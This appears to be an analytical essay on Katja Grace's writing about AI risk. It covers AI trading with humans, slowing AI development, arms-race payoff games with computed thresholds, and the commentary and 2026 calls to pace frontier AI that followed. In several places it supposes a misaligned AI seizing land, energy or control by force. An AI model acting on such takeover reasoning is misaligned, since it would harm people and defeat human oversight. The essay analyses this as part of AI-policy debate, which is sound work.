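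Their reply had 77 points and 18 comments in GreaterWrong's 2026 listing. Another reply, *Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments*, came from a reader who thought all three steps were likely and went through her objections to see whether any would change their mind. Grace's post received one formal review in the 2022 Review and came eighteenth in the final vote. According to *Voting Results for the 2022 Review*, the winner was Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", which gives reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone.

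### Would AI trade with us?

Even an AI that could overpower us might prefer to trade. A common reply is that humans don't trade with ants, presumably because we are powerful enough to take whatever we want from them. Grace disagreed with this explanation in "We don't trade with ants" (January 2023).

Grace argued that ants could do plenty of work worth paying for, such as cleaning pipes and narrow cracks, chasing other insects off crops, or leaving our kitchens when asked. We can't get this work by force, since killing an ant doesn't clean a pipe, and we can't trade for it because we can't tell ants what we want or agree on a price. Humans and AI systems can talk to each other, so the comparison with humans and ants leaves out the most important difference.

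GreaterWrong lists the post with 281 points and 110 comments, and it came 41st in its Review. Grace is right that a gap in power doesn't by itself rule out trade. The best objection is that being able to communicate doesn't guarantee anyone will want to keep you around. Horses can follow instructions, but people stopped using most of them for work once engines could do it more cheaply.

Economists sometimes answer that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, which is true, but the weaker party's wage may be too low to live on. A person needs land and energy, and an AI might get more out of using both to run machines. It could take the land and energy by force, even if it couldn't force a person to work willingly, so the difference in power would still matter.

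## Why does Grace say AI is not an arms race, and did readers accept slowing it down?

If a powerful AI might take what it wants by force, one obvious response is to hold off building it. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) asked why people who worried about extinction had given this option so little attention. She tentatively guessed that trying to slow AI down was a good idea, but she mainly argued that people should think about it before ruling it out.

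Grace counted several things as slowing down AI. Progress in general could slow, for example because funders spent less on it. Researchers could move from work that leads to dangerous systems to other work. Developers could also halt a category of work until they were confident it was safe, which might mean never building some systems.

Grace's strongest complaint was that people in AI safety applied a double standard. She said they had spent 15 years trying to design a godlike, perfectly good machine, undeterred by the ambition of the project. When that proved hard, they dismissed the alternative of stopping dangerous machines because it would require coordinating many people. Grace compared this to a friend who responds to a beach invitation by saying that a package might arrive and a jacket needs washing. If AI safety's founders had treated the obstacles to alignment that way in 2005,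 she wrote, they would have given up.

One commenter thought the comparison was unfair because companies were building godlike AI, while LessWrong's readers were "a bunch of nerds off to the side", some of whom studied how to point such systems at good targets. The difference is real, since a small group can do alignment research without anyone's permission but can't slow an industry that way. However, the companies would also have to adopt whatever the group discovered, so alignment needs some persuasion too.

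### Technologies that people held back

Grace listed technologies that people had delayed or avoided out of caution or ethics, to counter the common assumption that somebody will always build a valuable technology. She wrote that American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium killed 500,000 people a year. Geneticists agreed to pause some early experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, and then drew up rules for them. Hardly any country pursues human cloning or genetic modification of humans, even without a treaty against them.

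Progress can also be slow when nobody is trying to stop it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria. Nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930. Grace concluded that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people think.

Some readers took the same list as a warning. One argued that several of these technologies could have done enormous good, and that banning them was a failure to invest in developing them safely. Another pointed out that countries had held back nuclear power much more than nuclear weapons. If AI followed the same pattern, the world would lose many of the benefits and keep the military systems. Both objections are compatible with Grace's claim that restraint is common, but the second makes it less reassuring, because the most dangerous uses may be the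 hardest to restrain.

Grace also thought that people picture coordination too narrowly, as a worldwide treaty that everyone is tempted to break. Almost everyone avoids eating sand without a treaty, because it is a bad idea. Even people who find Victorian clothes beautiful rarely wear them in the street, because it would be strange. If AI is likely to kill the people who build it, good information might be enough to stop most of them. If only some people are convinced of the danger, stigma or similar laws in many places might still work.

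A commenter replied that the next AI system won't look like sand. The commenter argued that a system 1% better than today's best will usually bring prettier pictures or better predictions of protein shapes, and will kill everyone only if it crosses a line that nobody can locate. If 99 labs think the next step is too dangerous and one disagrees, that lab can still take it. Another reader answered the point about benefits by linking to an AI Impacts collection of technologies that people had resisted despite huge benefits.

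Grace's best answer to the problem of the lone lab is that a slowdown can be worth having even if it doesn't last. A one-year delay gives the world eight billion extra person-years, only a tiny part of which has to go to something useful, and politics and public opinion can change a lot in that time. She guessed that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI labs would produce a decent slowdown, but admitted she had little evidence for this.

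### When does building pay?

The most familiar objection to slowing down is that someone less careful, perhaps in China or at Facebook, would develop advanced AI first. This assumes that AI is an arms race, which Grace described as a game. Two players each choose whether to build weapons, and a player who builds loses 1. A player who ends the round with more weapons takes everything the other owns, which is worth 10. Each player does better by building, whatever the other does, but if both build, each loses 1 and gains nothing.

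She then supposed that if anyone builds, everything may be destroyed, which costs both players 10. In what she called the suicide race this is certain, and in a milder version it has a 50% chance of happening. These are the average payoffs:

| | Arms race (no doom) | Suicide race (certain doom) | 50% chance of doom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both build | −1 each | −11 each | −6 each |
| One builds | 9 for the builder, −10 for the other | −11 for the builder, −10 for the other | −1 for the builder, −10 for the other |
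| Neither builds | 0 each | 0 each | 0 each |

In the suicide race, you do better by not building even if your rival builds, because you lose 10 instead of 11. With a 50% chance of doom, the best choice is to copy the other player. Building alone is worse for you than nobody building, but if the other player builds, you lose 6 by building too and 10 by not building.

Grace noted that a low enough chance of doom would bring back the arms race, and a high enough chance would bring back the suicide race. She didn't calculate the thresholds, but they follow from her payoffs. If the chance of doom is *p*, building alone has an average payoff of 9 − 20*p* (9 if the world survives and −11 if it doesn't), which is positive only when *p* is below 45%. If the other player builds, joining in averages −1 − 10*p* and holding back gives −10, so joining in is better until *p* reaches 90%. Below 45%, then,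 building is the better choice whatever the other player does. Between 45% and 90%, it is better to copy the other player, and above 90%, it is better to hold back whatever the other player does.

According to Grace, the median AI researcher in surveys gave a 5–10% chance of AI destroying humanity. At those odds, her game would be an arms race. But she made up the payoffs, and it is odd to treat extinction as only as bad as losing to a rival. If the payoff for doom is −100 instead of −10, building alone stops being worthwhile at about an 8% chance of doom. The 90% threshold stays the same, because once a rival builds, your chance of doom in the game is the same whatever you do. So if you are sure that your rival will build, a worse payoff for extinction doesn't give you a reason to stop.

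That result depends on a second project adding no danger, which is hard to believe. Suppose that doom is a loss of 100 for each player, and each project separately has a 10% chance of causing it. If both players build, the chance of doom is 19% and each loses 20 on average. A player who holds back while the other builds loses 19 on average. So it's slightly better to stay out of a race that has already started, at a level of risk that many researchers consider realistic.

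Trust also matters in Grace's 50% game, where a player should build if they think there is more than a 20% chance that the other player will. Both players would prefer that nobody built, but modest suspicion is enough to make them both build. Grace therefore recommended talking to the other side, and didn't think it made sense to hold back silently while knowing that a mistaken opponent was racing.

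The game leaves out that real developers choose how fast to go, watch each other, and can share the benefits if AI turns out well. They can also do safety work that helps their rivals, which Grace included in a more complicated model. In one of her examples, AI built without safety work has a 7% chance of causing doom and a 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. Your rival is racing as fast as possible and, even with a safe AI, has a 5% chance of spoiling a future you would get right. If you race too, you have an even chance of winning. If you do only safety work, you will certainly lose, but half of that work will make your rival's AI safer.

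In Grace's model you should do nothing but safety work, even though this sounds like a reason to race. For a rough calculation, suppose that half the safety work removes half of both risks, and that an AI which avoids them is as good as a safe one. The chance of the best future is then about 84% if you race and 88% if you don't. Racing is better only if less than about 16% of your safety work helps your rival. In an imagined conversation in Grace's post, a friend questions whether it would help, since nobody knows whether the other side will use your research.

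One reader found it strange to discuss arms races with invented numbers while leaving out the obvious historical case, the race to build the atomic bomb in the Second World War. Physicists on the project considered whether a test might ignite the atmosphere, and carried on once their calculations persuaded them that it wouldn't. This suggests that people who fear a rival may look for reassurance about a catastrophic risk instead of abandoning the project, though in that case the reassurance was correct.

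### Thin ice

Grace (2023) made the argument in *AI Is Not an Arms Race*, published in Time magazine on 31 May. In an ordinary arms race, one side can get ahead and win, but in this case the winner may be the AI. She compared AI development to a crowd on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by stepping carefully, but one person reasons that another, Bob, might sprint, so it would be better to sprint first, a little more carefully than Bob would.

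In the Time essay, she also separated the interests of the people building AI from everyone else's. Most people don't care much whether Meta beats Microsoft, but researchers and investors who want fame and fortune may care a lot. This is an important addition to the games, where each player is a single unit with one set of payoffs. A founder who would get much of the prize but suffer only a tiny part of the harm from extinction can have good selfish reasons to race even when their country doesn't.

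### Would a delay make AI safer?

Rohin Shah, who had earlier argued with Grace about coherence, had read a draft and gave reasons to be sceptical of slowing down even if it were possible. He argued that chips and algorithms would keep improving during a delay, so developers could use all the accumulated improvements at once when they restarted, which might make it easier for a misaligned AI to take over. He also argued that restrictions would fall hardest on careful companies. The public might demand limits on companies that say they are building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, but less careful companies could call the same thing a powerful tool and carry on.

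The amount of unused capacity that builds up depends on what people slow down. Grace's list of options included restricting the production and sale of computing hardware, which would leave fewer spare chips to use later. But algorithms are harder to restrict. One commenter tentatively guessed that banning training runs above $10 million would bring AGI slightly sooner, because researchers would stop scaling up and look for better algorithms. Grace had acknowledged in the post that going fast now might make later progress smoother and safer. She thought such considerations could count for or against slowing down, and didn't try to settle them.

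A commenter called Mauricio wanted to prepare for a slowdown later, arguing that a year of safety research with advanced AI to study might be worth ten years with the systems of 2022, and that people would be more willing to stop once they had seen clear demonstrations of danger. Mauricio also gave the main counterargument, that replacing bad theories with good ones takes time however good the experiments are. Waiting for the right moment also requires people to recognise it and be ready to act, so some of the work Grace wanted would have to start early anyway.

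On the Effective Altruism Forum, Miles Brundage, who then worked on policy at OpenAI, agreed with many of Grace's points but not with putting them all under one heading. He preferred to define slowing down as reducing the rate at which AI capabilities improve, whether or not anyone uses them. By that definition, several of her examples wouldn't count, and she had given a better defence of AI policy in general than of slowing AI down. Some of her examples were also already happening. Her broad definition makes agreement easier, though, because someone can support safety rules for new models without wanting AI research to take longer.

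### Can outsiders be trusted to help?

Grace believed ordinary people were easier to convince than her colleagues assumed. A make-up artist at Sephora had ranted to her at length about the dangers of AI, and a driver in Santiago had agreed with her enthusiastically.

One commenter thought Grace was overestimating her support among the people who mattered. In the commenter's view, policymakers and most AI experts considered the risk too speculative to outweigh the benefits, so they wouldn't recognise the payoffs in her games. If they came to believe in the risk, governments could spend tens of billions of dollars on safety research, and many other things would become possible. The commenter therefore wanted to produce better evidence first, and thought that pretending to have more support would lead to bad plans.

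Oliver Habryka replied that nobody really knew what voters and policymakers wanted, and that many people seemed afraid of AI. Habryka also relied on informal conversations, including some with Uber drivers, and called them a terrible sample. Another reader pointed out that opposition to genetically modified crops had slowed their adoption, even though that opposition was weaker than concern about climate change. The reply was that fossil fuels run through the whole economy and are expensive to replace, whereas the crops were new. AI was more like the crops in 2022 than it is today, because so many people now use it at work.

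Habryka's comment started a longer argument. Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works on AI risk, had been saying for years that everyday people could understand the danger. He asked whether LessWrong had systematically underrated outsiders and planned more drastic actions as a result. In an earlier post, he had suggested that AI companies could show worrying capabilities to influential outsiders, who would then help with regulation. John Wentworth had replied by asking why governments would ban frightening AI when they hadn't banned gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. The reply got 139 karma, which Critch took as a sign that readers reliably cheered when someone said outsiders couldn't be trusted.

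Habryka disagreed, saying that Critch's earlier post had itself received about 100 karma and that Wentworth's question was the right one to ask. Habryka accepted that outsiders might recognise the danger but worried about what they would do next, since many people who recognised it went to work on making AI more capable. The pandemic and the fraud at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had made Habryka more pessimistic about coordinating with others. Another commenter drew the opposite lesson from FTX, whose founder had been a prominent member of the effective altruism movement. This commenter suggested that perhaps the community should trust its own members less, and that outsiders would then look no worse by comparison.

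Readers also disputed Wentworth's example. One commenter pointed out that the United States had already imposed costly restrictions on selling AI chips to China, but had done nothing on that scale about dangerous virus research. The restrictions show that governments can take AI seriously, but their purpose was to keep a rival behind, so they are at least as much evidence of racing as of restraint.

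### What readers made of it

Grace's post has 551 points and 182 comments in GreaterWrong's listing, while the next-highest post from that month has 354 points. A LessWrong moderator featured it despite being broadly sceptical of existing coordination efforts. The post came fourth in the 2022 Review.

One reviewer called the post among the most important of 2022 and guessed that it had been very influential. Around the time it appeared, the reviewer and many others had started to treat slowing down AI as a goal. Another reviewer thought it had helped change the prevailing view. These are first-hand reports, but we can't tell from them how much of the change was due to the post rather than to other events. OpenAI had released ChatGPT three weeks earlier, and Grace wrote that other people had lately been coming to the same opinion as her.

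The reviewer who praised the post so highly also worried about what followed. The reviewer argued that technology has driven most of humanity's success, so there should be a strong presumption against stopping any of it. Many popular arguments for slowing AI, such as lost jobs, copyright violations and disinformation, would also count against a large share of other technologies. Campaigners who fear extinction may be tempted to use these arguments because they win support. The reviewer thought that allying with people who make these arguments was probably worthwhile, but found it hard to do so without absorbing their beliefs.

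Grace's own case is less open to this objection because it relies on AI being unusually dangerous. But she also argued that people don't need to understand a technology to slow it down, and that clumsy regulation and general dislike work quite well. Anyone who accepts this has less reason to care whether a popular argument is a good one.

### From arms race to Trojan horse

More than three years later, Grace (2026) was still arguing for the same distinction in *AI as a Trojan horse race*. She argued that companies building AI quickly doesn't show that building it quickly is in their interests. Denying that there is a race sounds absurd, because AI companies say they are racing and behave as if they are. But she imagined chess champions playing fiercely at an event where all the prizes are for checkers, who are certainly playing chess but won't win anything by it.

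Grace's new analogy compares AI development to several cities, each hurrying to drag a large wooden horse through its gates before its enemies do. Nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or enemy soldiers, so she argues that a city shouldn't want the biggest horse in its own town square just because other cities are pulling theirs in.

The image is a good reply to someone who treats the race itself as proof that racing is wise, but a weaker one to someone who thinks a rival's horse would endanger everybody. In the 50% game, building is your best reply to a rival who builds, even if the rival does so by mistake, so other people's foolish behaviour can still change your incentives.

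Later in 2026, some of the people building AI asked for help to slow down. In the July open letter "Pacing the Frontier", more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September, with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" in November, Amodei proposed letting governments block risky training and having companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

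Amodei opposes a general pause, but blocking risky training fits Grace's 2022 description of halting some work until it is safe. The calls also suggest that at least some players would rather not race, as is true both in an ordinary arms race and in Grace's alternatives to it. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that the companies would shape the rules for their own benefit.
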